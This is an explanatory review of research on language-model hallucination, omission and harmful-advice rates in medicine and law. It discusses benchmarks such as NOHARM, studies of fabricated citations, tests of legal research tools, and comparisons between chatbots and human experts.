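Marking is simplest when the answer can be compared with a document. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked each note. Sentences with no basis in the transcript counted as hallucinations, and relevant details missing from the note counted as omissions. The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. When they disagreed, a clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided.

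Medical advice can't be checked against a transcript, so the markers first need to agree on a standard. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) based 100 cases on requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. For each case, they listed about 42 possible actions, good and bad, such as ordering a urine test or prescribing opioids. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

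| Rating | What counts as an error | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe |
| 8 | Leaving the action out | Moderate |
| 7 | Leaving the action out | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | Nothing, because the benefit is uncertain | None |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild |
| 2 | Recommending the action | Moderate |
| 1 | Recommending the action | Severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Their ratings fell within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. This is a loose definition of agreement, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 meet it but range from mild to severe. The physicians gave identical or nearly identical ratings 84% of the time.

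A language model marked the chatbots' replies in place of the physicians, by picking out the actions in each reply and matching them to the list. On a sample, its agreement with physicians was 0.80 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Physicians' agreement with one another was 0.78, so the model seems to be an adequate substitute.

The main score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. If a case calls for one vital action, two moderately important ones and four minor ones, the weights total 44. A plan that includes everything except the vital action has a recall of 20 ÷ 44, or 45%, compared with 24 ÷ 44, or 55%, for a plan that includes only the vital action.

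Clinicians who agree that an answer is wrong may still classify the error differently. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, GPT-5 repeatedly suggested giving the bone drug zoledronic acid every six months for three years. Doctors use that schedule for osteoporosis, but cancer patients typically get the drug every 3 to 12 weeks, so GPT-5 had clearly substituted one schedule for another. Three of the four experts marked the suggestion as incorrect and the fourth marked it as a hallucination. A study's hallucination rate could therefore depend on which expert marked the answers.

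A plain count of hallucinations also gives an invented citation the same weight as an invented treatment. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) instead sort orthodontic errors into clinical, operational and epistemic tiers, by what a clinician who relied on them would do. Of their 100 questions, 45 name something that doesn't exist, so the markers know in advance that any detailed explanation of it is unfounded.

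### False details in a patient's case

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave chatbots fictional cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. The chatbots routinely explained the invented term as if it were real, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. One of the terms was "renal stormblood rebound echo", as HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* reports.

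The study, published in August 2025, gave six models 300 cases containing a false detail, which they went along with between 50% and 82% of the time. A one-line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate lowered the average from 66% to 44%, according to EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*. That is a reduction of a third, though one of the researchers described it as cutting errors "nearly in half".

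This is a harder test than asking a chatbot whether a term exists, because the user asks about the patient and the chatbot has to point out, unprompted, that part of the case makes no sense. Doctors seldom invent diseases, but a typing or dictation error could produce a term just as meaningless.

*New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 with similar methods, and the default rate doesn't seem to have fallen. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a machine-written summary of that paper, gives GPT-5's rate as 65% without the warning and under 8% with it. If those figures are right, GPT-5 could usually recognize that something was wrong but mostly didn't act on it until told to be careful. Gemini 3.6 Flash showed a similar gap with invented names.

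In February 2026 the Mount Sinai group published a larger study, this time using false advice instead of invented terms. The researchers added one fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie*. The models fell for errors in discharge notes more often than for errors in social media posts, as Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports. (Mount Sinai's release mentions nine models and Reuters twenty.)

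The cold milk result is more worrying in one respect, because the models' training data probably included enough about bleeding for them to reject the advice. But accepting bad advice about a real condition is a different error from explaining a condition that doesn't exist, so the 2026 study can't show whether the earlier rates have fallen.

### References that don't support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an October 2026 article, points out that a list of sources often shows only that the sources exist, not that they support the specific claim or suit the reader's purpose.

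*Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots in late 2023 on how common certain diseases are. ChatGPT-4 cited 20 different sources, all of which existed, but only 27 of its 52 citations led to the information needed to answer the question. Google's Bard cited 65 different sources, nine of them made up, and only 10 of its 109 citations were relevant. One nonexistent paper was cited with a real journal, volume and issue, but the page numbers didn't exist and the identifier led to an unrelated article.

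Researchers at Stanford built SourceCheckup, a program that tests for such errors on a large scale. It writes questions like those people post on medical forums, collects a chatbot's answers and checks each claim against the cited sources. An early version covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* reports that most of the models had difficulty producing relevant sources. The program's verdicts matched a consensus of physicians more often than individual physicians' verdicts matched one another.

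SourceCheckup also found that answers with working links often weren't fully supported by the linked pages, even when the model could search. Search can therefore eliminate most invented sources but still leave false attributions, which are harder to notice because the links open real pages.

In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored above the average senior resident on a postgraduate orthopaedics examination but still fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references. The bad references accompanied right answers as well as wrong ones, so a correct answer was no sign that its citations were sound. These studies cover different fields and measure different things, so we cannot say how much the rate has fallen since Bard.

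The share of citations that chatbots invent may also depend on the topic. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, found that it varied among ten topics in neurocritical care. One expert chose the topics without accounting for how much research exists on each, so the result doesn't show that chatbots invent more citations where there is less research.

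### Invented and missing content in clinical notes

Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 450 notes, 25 for each of 18 ways of producing them.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

The notes had about nine omissions for every hallucination. The omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate because the two rates have different denominators.

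Doctors rated 44% of hallucinations major, compared with 17% of omissions, and Asgari and colleagues conclude from this that hallucinations are more likely to harm patients. This holds for any single error, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A doctor checking a finished note will also find a false sentence easier to spot than a missing one.

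About 30% of the hallucinations contradicted something in the consultation. For example, a note might say that a patient has no drug allergies when the patient has just mentioned one. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section, which often contains instructions for colleagues or the patient.

The number of major hallucinations in GPT-4's notes depended heavily on its instructions. When it had to extract a list of facts before writing, the 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations. Another set of instructions without that step led to 4. The best version of the instructions led to 2, with no major omissions. An earlier study found that notes written by people contained an average of one error and four omissions, so a well-designed system may match or beat human note-takers. However, the team was refining its own product and changed the instructions after seeing earlier results,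 so the best version might do worse on new consultations.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may well write better notes, but newer models aren't always more accurate. In reading medical scans, a different task, GPT-5's readings included at least one nonexistent finding in 60% of examinations, up from 46.8% for the older GPT-4V, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5*. GPT-5 also had a higher omission rate, 22.2% compared with 16.2%.

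### Harmful advice

In May and June 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of these errors were omissions.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting the oncologist and referring the patient urgently to an allergy specialist. The marking program found no errors in this plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised trying again with a slower infusion and extra medication.

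For comparison, Wu and colleagues calculated what would happen if the doctor did nothing at all. This had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any model. Following a chatbot's advice was therefore safer than inaction on average, though that is a low bar. (Physicians also attempted these cases, with results described later.)

The omission figure probably overstates how often the models lacked the relevant knowledge. The marking program often counted an action as missing when the reply implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might not treat as part of the question. General models also did better when Wu and colleagues asked them for complete answers and showed them an example. A patient could still be harmed if a doctor took an incomplete reply for a full plan.

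The four clinical search tools had the lowest rates of severe error and did not differ significantly from one another. Every model did worse when Wu and colleagues changed details that shouldn't have altered the advice, such as an unrelated item of medical history, but the search tools were less affected than the others.

*IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omission than from harmful recommendations, on average, in all six models it tested. GPT-5.2, for instance, scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for harmful recommendations. But Claude Opus assigned the scores, and it was also one of the models tested and got the lowest omission score, so the scores are weaker evidence than ratings by physicians.

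It isn't clear whether harmful advice has become rarer. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an earlier study of 222 patient questions in which 5% to 13% of replies from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B were unsafe. That range overlaps with NOHARM's, but the NOHARM cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and a reply could fail by leaving something out. Running old and new models on the same cases would be more informative, and NOHARM's public leaderboard makes this possible.

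### Where errors gather within medicine

When Zhu and colleagues asked chatbots how many Americans have certain diseases, the answers were less accurate for rare diseases than for common ones. The common diseases were hypertension and diabetes, and the rare ones were laryngeal cancer and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. They counted an answer as accurate if it was within 10% of the published figure.

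| Chatbot, late 2023 | Common diseases | Rare diseases | Wrong answers | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 82% | 70% | 9 of 42 | 1 of 42 |
| Bard | 64% | 35% | 15 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73% | 15% | 7 of 42 | 16 of 42 |

All three differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but only ChatGPT-3.5's is statistically significant, and four diseases are too few to represent common and rare diseases in general. ChatGPT-3.5 was the least accurate overall, yet it gave the fewest wrong answers because it so often failed to answer. When the researchers gave ChatGPT-4 documents containing the correct figures, its accuracy rose from 76% to almost 90%, but it still got some answers wrong.

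Doses are also risky because the same drug can have several correct schedules, and a model may choose one that belongs to another disease, as GPT-5 did with zoledronic acid. Its suggestion looked plausible because it was standard practice for the other disease. Questions about a single well-documented drug can be much easier. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly answered every question about using methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis.

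Chatbots had difficulty with herbs and supplements, even well-known ones. In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026) chose 26 substances that cancer patients often ask about, including turmeric, green tea and vitamin D. They asked five questions about each, on topics such as side effects and interactions with cancer drugs. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with one another fairly well (kappa 0.66 to 0.74).

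| System | Correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| AboutHerbsAI, which retrieves from the hospital's own articles | 92.3% | 84.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.5% | 88.5% |
| Best of the nine general models on each measure | 61.5% | 88.5% |

The percentages are shares of the 26 substances, not of the answers. If a substance counted as correct only when all five of its answers were free of false information, 61.5% would correspond to about 91% accuracy per answer, and 92.3% to about 98%. Small chances of error would then have added up across the five answers, as they do across the statements in a long description.

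The large amount of misinformation about natural cures in the text that models train on is a likelier cause of these errors than a lack of text about the substances, because Hou and colleagues deliberately chose substances with extensive clinical research. Training on more text would not help much if it repeated the same false claims, but retrieving from a curated database avoids them. The comparison favours AboutHerbsAI, however, because its database covered every substance in the test. It wouldn't have the same advantage for a herb without an article, or for research newer than the articles.

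Chatbots seem to make fewer outright mistakes about well-known bacteria, but many of their answers are incomplete. In *Assessment of the efficacy of ChatGPT responses to bacterial species-specific questions*, Dinasha, Nissanka and colleagues (2026) rated 0.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers as inaccurate, 43.2% as mixed or incomplete and 56.3% as accurate. They counted how many expected keywords each answer contained, and rated an answer "inaccurate" only if it contained none. An answer with several keywords and a false statement about the right antibiotic would not count as inaccurate, so 0.5% is not a reliable error rate.

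Chatbots are also weak on recent changes in guidelines. *Artificial intelligence in medical and biological research* reports that ChatGPT often gives outdated or oversimplified information, and that the risk is higher in niche specialties and on questions that depend on the newest evidence. *Generative artificial intelligence in lung cancer care* warns of treatment advice that conflicts with current guidelines. Most of the training text may give the old recommendation, as with species whose conservation status has changed. Standard tests can miss these errors. Zhu and colleagues, for example, asked only about years before 2021 because ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021.

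### Why examination scores are so much higher

*The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026) combines 207 results from 41 studies of examination questions in the basic medical sciences. The studies were published between January 2022 and August 2025.

| Models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 59% |
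| GPT-4 | 82% |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 90% |
| Claude 3 to 3.7 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% |
| Gemini | 76% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 69% |

These scores are meaningful, but examinations are easier for a language model than requests for advice. Examinations mostly cover settled knowledge that every medical student learns and that textbooks and study guides repeat many times. The theory and experiments described earlier both predict that models will do well on such facts.

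Examiners also select the facts that the student needs. A doctor's question can leave out an important test result and include irrelevant ones. Wu and colleagues kept some irrelevant details in their cases, and the models did worse on altered versions, which suggests that such details mislead them.

Multiple-choice questions also include the right answer among the options. A model that could answer 80% of the questions correctly and narrow the rest down to two options would score 90% on average by guessing between them. An open question provides no such list, and a chatbot may state its answer as fact even when it has only a 50% chance of naming the right drug.

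Like other short questions, examination questions can't detect omissions. A model could pick isotretinoin as the acne drug a pregnant woman must avoid, yet not mention the risk in pregnancy when a patient asks how to treat severe acne.

Another possible explanation is that the models were trained on web pages that contained the examination questions. Cheverko and colleagues found little sign of this. Whether the questions were likely to be online explained less than 3% of the variation in scores, although the researchers often had to infer how likely that was from clues in the published studies.

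Much medical research describes models that companies have since replaced, which matters because the model version explained about 55% of the variation among OpenAI's results. Dinasha and colleagues published results in August 2026 that included answers from GPT-3.5 in February 2024. The herb study appeared in July 2026, but all nine of its general models date from 2023 or 2024. Its 61.5% figure is a good reason for caution about chatbots from that period, but it is a poor estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would be right about herbs such as turmeric.

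## Law: answers marked by lawyers

Law is a good subject for testing chatbots because courts publish their decisions, most of them with a citation that anyone can look up. The citation of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 US decision against racially segregated schools, is 347 U.S. 483, so it starts on page 483 of volume 347 of the *U.S. Reports*. If a chatbot invents a case, a checker can usually find out in minutes.

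A real case can still be the wrong one to cite. According to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), invented cases are the simplest failure, because a real case must also support the claim, apply in the right jurisdiction and still be valid on the relevant date. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson used court filings to draw up a list of five errors.

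| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which no court decided |
| Mismatched name | A citation for "Tinch v. Video Industrial Services" that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Wrong page | Page 511 given for a passage on page 514 |
| Altered quotation | Words attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* that aren't in the decision |
| Misrepresented content | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real case, cited for a rule about defamation that it doesn't contain |

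A reader can find the errors in the first two rows by searching for the citation, but has to read the decision to find the others.

### Errors by court and by case

The most detailed study of legal errors covers models that are now obsolete. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, where most cases begin. They asked each model more than 200,000 questions. The 14 tasks ranged from naming the court to stating the central holding, the legal rule the decision establishes.

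The first version of the study tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which hallucinated in at least 75% of answers about a court's main ruling, according to Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024). The final version added GPT-4, and the lowest rate fell to 63%. Of all the questions with answers in existing records, GPT-4 hallucinated on 58%, the lowest share, and Llama 2 on 88%, the highest.

No database of holdings existed to check the answers against, so the researchers asked each question about a holding twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions between the two answers. This method misses any error that a model repeats, so it gives only a minimum hallucination rate, and the true rate may have been much higher. Liu and colleagues checked 300 of these answers by hand and found only 42 without a hallucination.

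All the models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. This is partly because the court is easier to name in Supreme Court cases. A citation to the *U.S. Reports* shows that the Supreme Court decided the case, while a model asked to name a district court has 94 to choose from.

Prominence also affected accuracy among Supreme Court cases. Dahl and colleagues ranked cases by their position in the network of citations between decisions. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply only among roughly the top tenth of cases. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest cases and least common for those from 1953 to 1969. Among the appeals courts, reputation was an imperfect guide to accuracy. The models did well on the influential courts covering California and New York, but they did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

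Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of question. The models did best when asked whether a case existed, partly because they tended to say yes about any case, real or fake. They did little better than chance at judging whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed. When they misidentified the author of an opinion, they often named a famous judge. Llama 2, for example, attributed far too many opinions to Justice Joseph Story.

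Dahl and colleagues also asked the chatbots about dissents that judges never wrote, and when the Supreme Court had overruled cases that were in fact still valid. Llama 2 rejected nearly all of these false premises, but often by denying that a real case or judge existed. It did badly on ordinary questions because it made the same false denials there.

### Commercial tools that search legal databases

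Legal publishers sell research tools that retrieve documents before answering, and some have advertised them as avoiding hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools in spring 2024 for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They *preregistered* the study, filing their questions publicly before the test so that they could not later pick ones that made the tools look bad.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
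|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Bar examination questions |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a 1994 opinion |

The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. An answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would therefore be a hallucination if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A second marker, who hadn't seen the original marks, agreed with them on 85% of 48 sampled answers.

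The last column below is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 17% | About half |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. It searched only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, which often didn't cover the question. Both tools, and Westlaw's, hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without search. But when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, their answers weren't significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

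Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw's had more room for mistakes. Lexis+ AI made errors in 17% of its answers. At the same rate of errors per word, that figure would have been about 26% if its answers had been as long as Westlaw's. Length therefore explains perhaps half the gap between their error rates.

The tools were most accurate on false-premise questions. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected the user's mistake, while Ask Practical Law AI mostly refused to answer. But Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined the majority in the decision establishing a right to same-sex marriage, and when one user claimed she had dissented, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the claim and attributed the dissent to her views on international copyright.

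This is weak evidence that false premises are no longer a problem, because there were only 22 such questions and some were absurd. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without lawyers often describe their problems using popular misconceptions about the law. These are probably harder for a model to detect than an absurd premise such as the theft of sunlight.

### How retrieval fails

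A tool's search may return the wrong documents because it looks for similar wording. Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude" to answer a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", an unrelated term that concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. For a bar examination question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI found documents about dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on negligence law. The tool would have had to identify the legal issue before searching to find the right documents.

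The model may also misread the right document. Judges describe the losing side's arguments and the decisions of lower courts before giving their own ruling, so a sentence in an opinion may state the opposite of what the court decided. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage described an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant.

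An overruled case is harder to catch because its text doesn't change when a later court rejects it. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars without a warrant as valid, and cited the decision that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool removed citations to cases with a warning flag but kept the claims that relied on them, which would make the least reliable claims the hardest to check.

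The researchers compared the retrieved documents with the answers to estimate what contributed to each hallucination. The columns add up to more than 100% because a hallucination can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the best documents | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that didn't apply, such as an overruled case | 38% | 23% | 34% |
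| Reasoned wrongly or misread a source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI would probably have gained most from better search, and Westlaw's tool from a better model. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so they may now misread decisions less often, but even an excellent model can't use a decision that the search doesn't find.

### The publishers' objections and newer tools

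Both publishers disputed the findings, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its internal tests had found a lower rate, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). It was reasonable to object that the study's first version had tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. But the result for Thomson Reuters got worse when the researchers added the main tool in the May 2024 update described in Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*. LexisNexis said it promised only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, which would be true even if a link led to a real but irrelevant case.

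Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and don't present 17% to 33% as the error rate in everyday use. Unlike the Vals study described later, their study didn't have lawyers answer the same questions for comparison.

LLRX cautions that the publishers have since replaced the tools in the study, Lexis with Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw with CoCounsel that August. One example shows that the newer tools can still produce errors, but not how often they do. In April 2026 a US appeals court criticized a lawyer whose brief, prepared with CoCounsel, cited real cases but contained false quotations.

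*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of newer features that Westlaw and Lexis advertise as comparing the laws of all 50 US states. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and compared the answers with a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. An earlier study with the same questions, *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025), had found that retrieval helped general chatbots considerably, but that they still missed important features of state law.

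Westlaw's feature was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. By the researchers' figures, a program that always answered yes would have scored 50%. Westlaw's feature answered yes far too often. For example, it counted laws that let a state deduct child support from unemployment payments as permission to deduct overpaid food stamps. Lexis's feature answered yes too rarely and found only 29% of the laws in the survey. On one set of 24 questions, it changed half its answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

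The comparison wasn't entirely fair to Westlaw, because its feature accepted only 300 characters and the researchers had to cut most of the background from their questions. The government survey was also incomplete. STARA, a tool built by members of the same research group, scored 83% at first, but the researchers raised its score to 92% after finding that 135 of its 181 apparent false positives were real laws that the government lawyers had missed.

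The commercial scores were not corrected in the same way. In a sample of questions, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives turned out to be right, so a full correction would probably raise its score only slightly. Lexis's score might fall, because a "no" from its feature was marked correct wherever the lawyers had missed a law.

### Law outside the United States

Most legal tests use American law. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots' answers about the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, using 100 problems from an online legal advice forum with clues to the location removed. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Each had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarize it. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the law.

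| Place | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The first column includes some small mistakes, such as citing the wrong subsection for an otherwise accurate summary. The major errors are therefore more informative, and they were almost twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles.

For Sydney, 39% of the answers citing Australia's national employment law contained a hallucination, as did all 32 answers citing the tenancy law of New South Wales, Sydney's state. Curran and colleagues suggest that less training text discusses the laws of smaller jurisdictions, which fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls as relevant documents become rarer. The answers for Los Angeles also relied mainly on state law, so state law can't be the problem in itself, but California has almost five times as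 many people as New South Wales. Los Angeles may also have been easier because its answers drew on only 37 different laws, compared with 78 for London.

The researchers asked the models each question ten times. The answers that the models repeated most often were the least likely to contain a hallucination, so a user could ask a question several times and compare the answers as a rough check.

### Are invented cases becoming rarer, and are misdescribed ones?

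Magesh and colleagues' 17% to 33% is the share of responses that fabricate a citation, misstate the law, or cite a real source that doesn't support the claim. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) wrongly describes this figure as the share of responses with fabricated citations.

Invented cases are much rarer than they were in 2023, but the decline hasn't been steady. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or had a different name.

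| Model | Hallucinated citations | Chance of at least one in a document with ten citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% | 49% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes errors occur independently. The actual risk per document also depends on how many cases a model cites, and newer models cite more. The GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases but had the lowest rate, so citing more obscure cases does not seem to explain the increase in newer models. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, so these figures don't show whether the increase has continued.

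No comparable series exists for misdescribed cases, because Liu and colleagues' count leaves them out and the other studies used different questions. By late 2024 they were clearly a separate problem from invented citations. In Curran and colleagues' test, 54% of answers contained some hallucination, but only 0.5% cited a law that didn't exist. False attribution is also common in documents that reach court. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public tracker of AI errors lists 2,203 court matters, and that in 933 of them someone cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support.

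Demir's own experiment tests whether newer models can recognize a wrong description. It uses 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each with the description of a cited case removed. In the standard version, models choose the missing description from five options. In a second version, Demir replaced the correct option in 1,670 passages with a similar holding from another case and added "none of these" to every list.

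| Model | Accuracy in the original test | Chose a wrong holding when the right one was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 67% | 86% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash did far better than the 2024 model, but Claude Haiku 5.5 did only slightly better. These are all relatively cheap models, and Demir used low reasoning settings, so the best current models may make fewer mistakes. The options also include tempting wrong answers that a chatbot wouldn't be given when writing freely.

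When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if another model chose the same option, wrong choices fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all passages. But the share of passages sent to a person for review even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. For a lawyer, that is probably a good trade, since an unnecessary check takes a few minutes and a wrong citation can lead to a court penalty.

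Automatic checking of finished documents is less precise. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It found 84% of the errors overall, including 83% of the misrepresented holdings but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Judging from their figures, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

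## Chatbots and experts given the same questions

A chatbot's 20% error rate on legal questions is alarming if lawyers get 5% of the same questions wrong, but reassuring if they get 40% wrong. Most of the studies in which clinicians or lawyers marked chatbots' answers give no human error rate for comparison. A few studies in law, conservation and medicine include one, and a physics study comes close.

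### Lawyers and legal research tools

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialized research tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms supplied 200 questions about US law, with reference answers. The lawyers came from a US firm and were all experienced in research for clients. They had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. They timed themselves and averaged about 23 minutes per question, according to Legal Tech Monitor. The AI tools took seconds or minutes.

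Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI tools averaged 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%. These figures are average marks, not shares of questions answered correctly. Each answer earned 3 points if it was right with at most trivial omissions, 2 or 1 if it reached the right conclusion with gaps or mistakes, and 0 if it was wrong or missing, so someone who always reached the right conclusion but always left out a minor point would score 67%.

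The lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI tools, and lost marks mainly because their short answers left out parts of the reference answer. The nine-point gap may come from lawyers writing more briefly than the marking scheme required, and it doesn't show that they were wrong more often.

Lawyers led on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI attributes their advantage to understanding context, comparing several jurisdictions and using judgment to combine sources. The second of these is doubtful, because only ChatGPT kept up its usual score on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Some of the published examples show very large differences in both directions:

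| Question | Lawyers | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| What can a buyer claim in California if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker? | 100% | 3% to 80% |
| Does the Federal Trade Commission regulate nonprofit organizations? | 18% | 80% to 100% |
| What are the new thresholds in a certain rule on commodity trading? | 98% to 100% | 98% to 100% |

The lawyers recognized that the first question was about selling securities, while some of the AI tools treated it as a real estate question. On the second question, the lawyers gave the general rule but didn't explain the exceptions.

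Vals AI also reports that AI beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions they won. Averaged over all questions, that would put AI at least 21 points ahead, but no single tool led by more than 9. Vals AI may have compared the lawyers with whichever tool did best on each question. That would overstate how well AI does in practice, because a user doesn't know in advance which tool will do best.

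Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the largest legal publishers, didn't take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, as the rules allowed. The answers date from July 2025, so current models may do better.

### Conservation experts and their own database

The Conservation Evidence database summarizes studies that test ways of protecting wildlife, such as putting up nest boxes. In *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025) asked ten models from 2024 multiple-choice questions about the database. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions, and two members of the database team selected 45 that were clear and had one right answer. Six other members of the team answered them using the database, taking a median of about 2 minutes 20 seconds per question.

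When a search program supplied each model with two documents from the database, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both scored 97.8%, and the experts averaged 94.8%. The difference of between one and two questions wasn't statistically significant. The best search method found the right document 88.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the experts.

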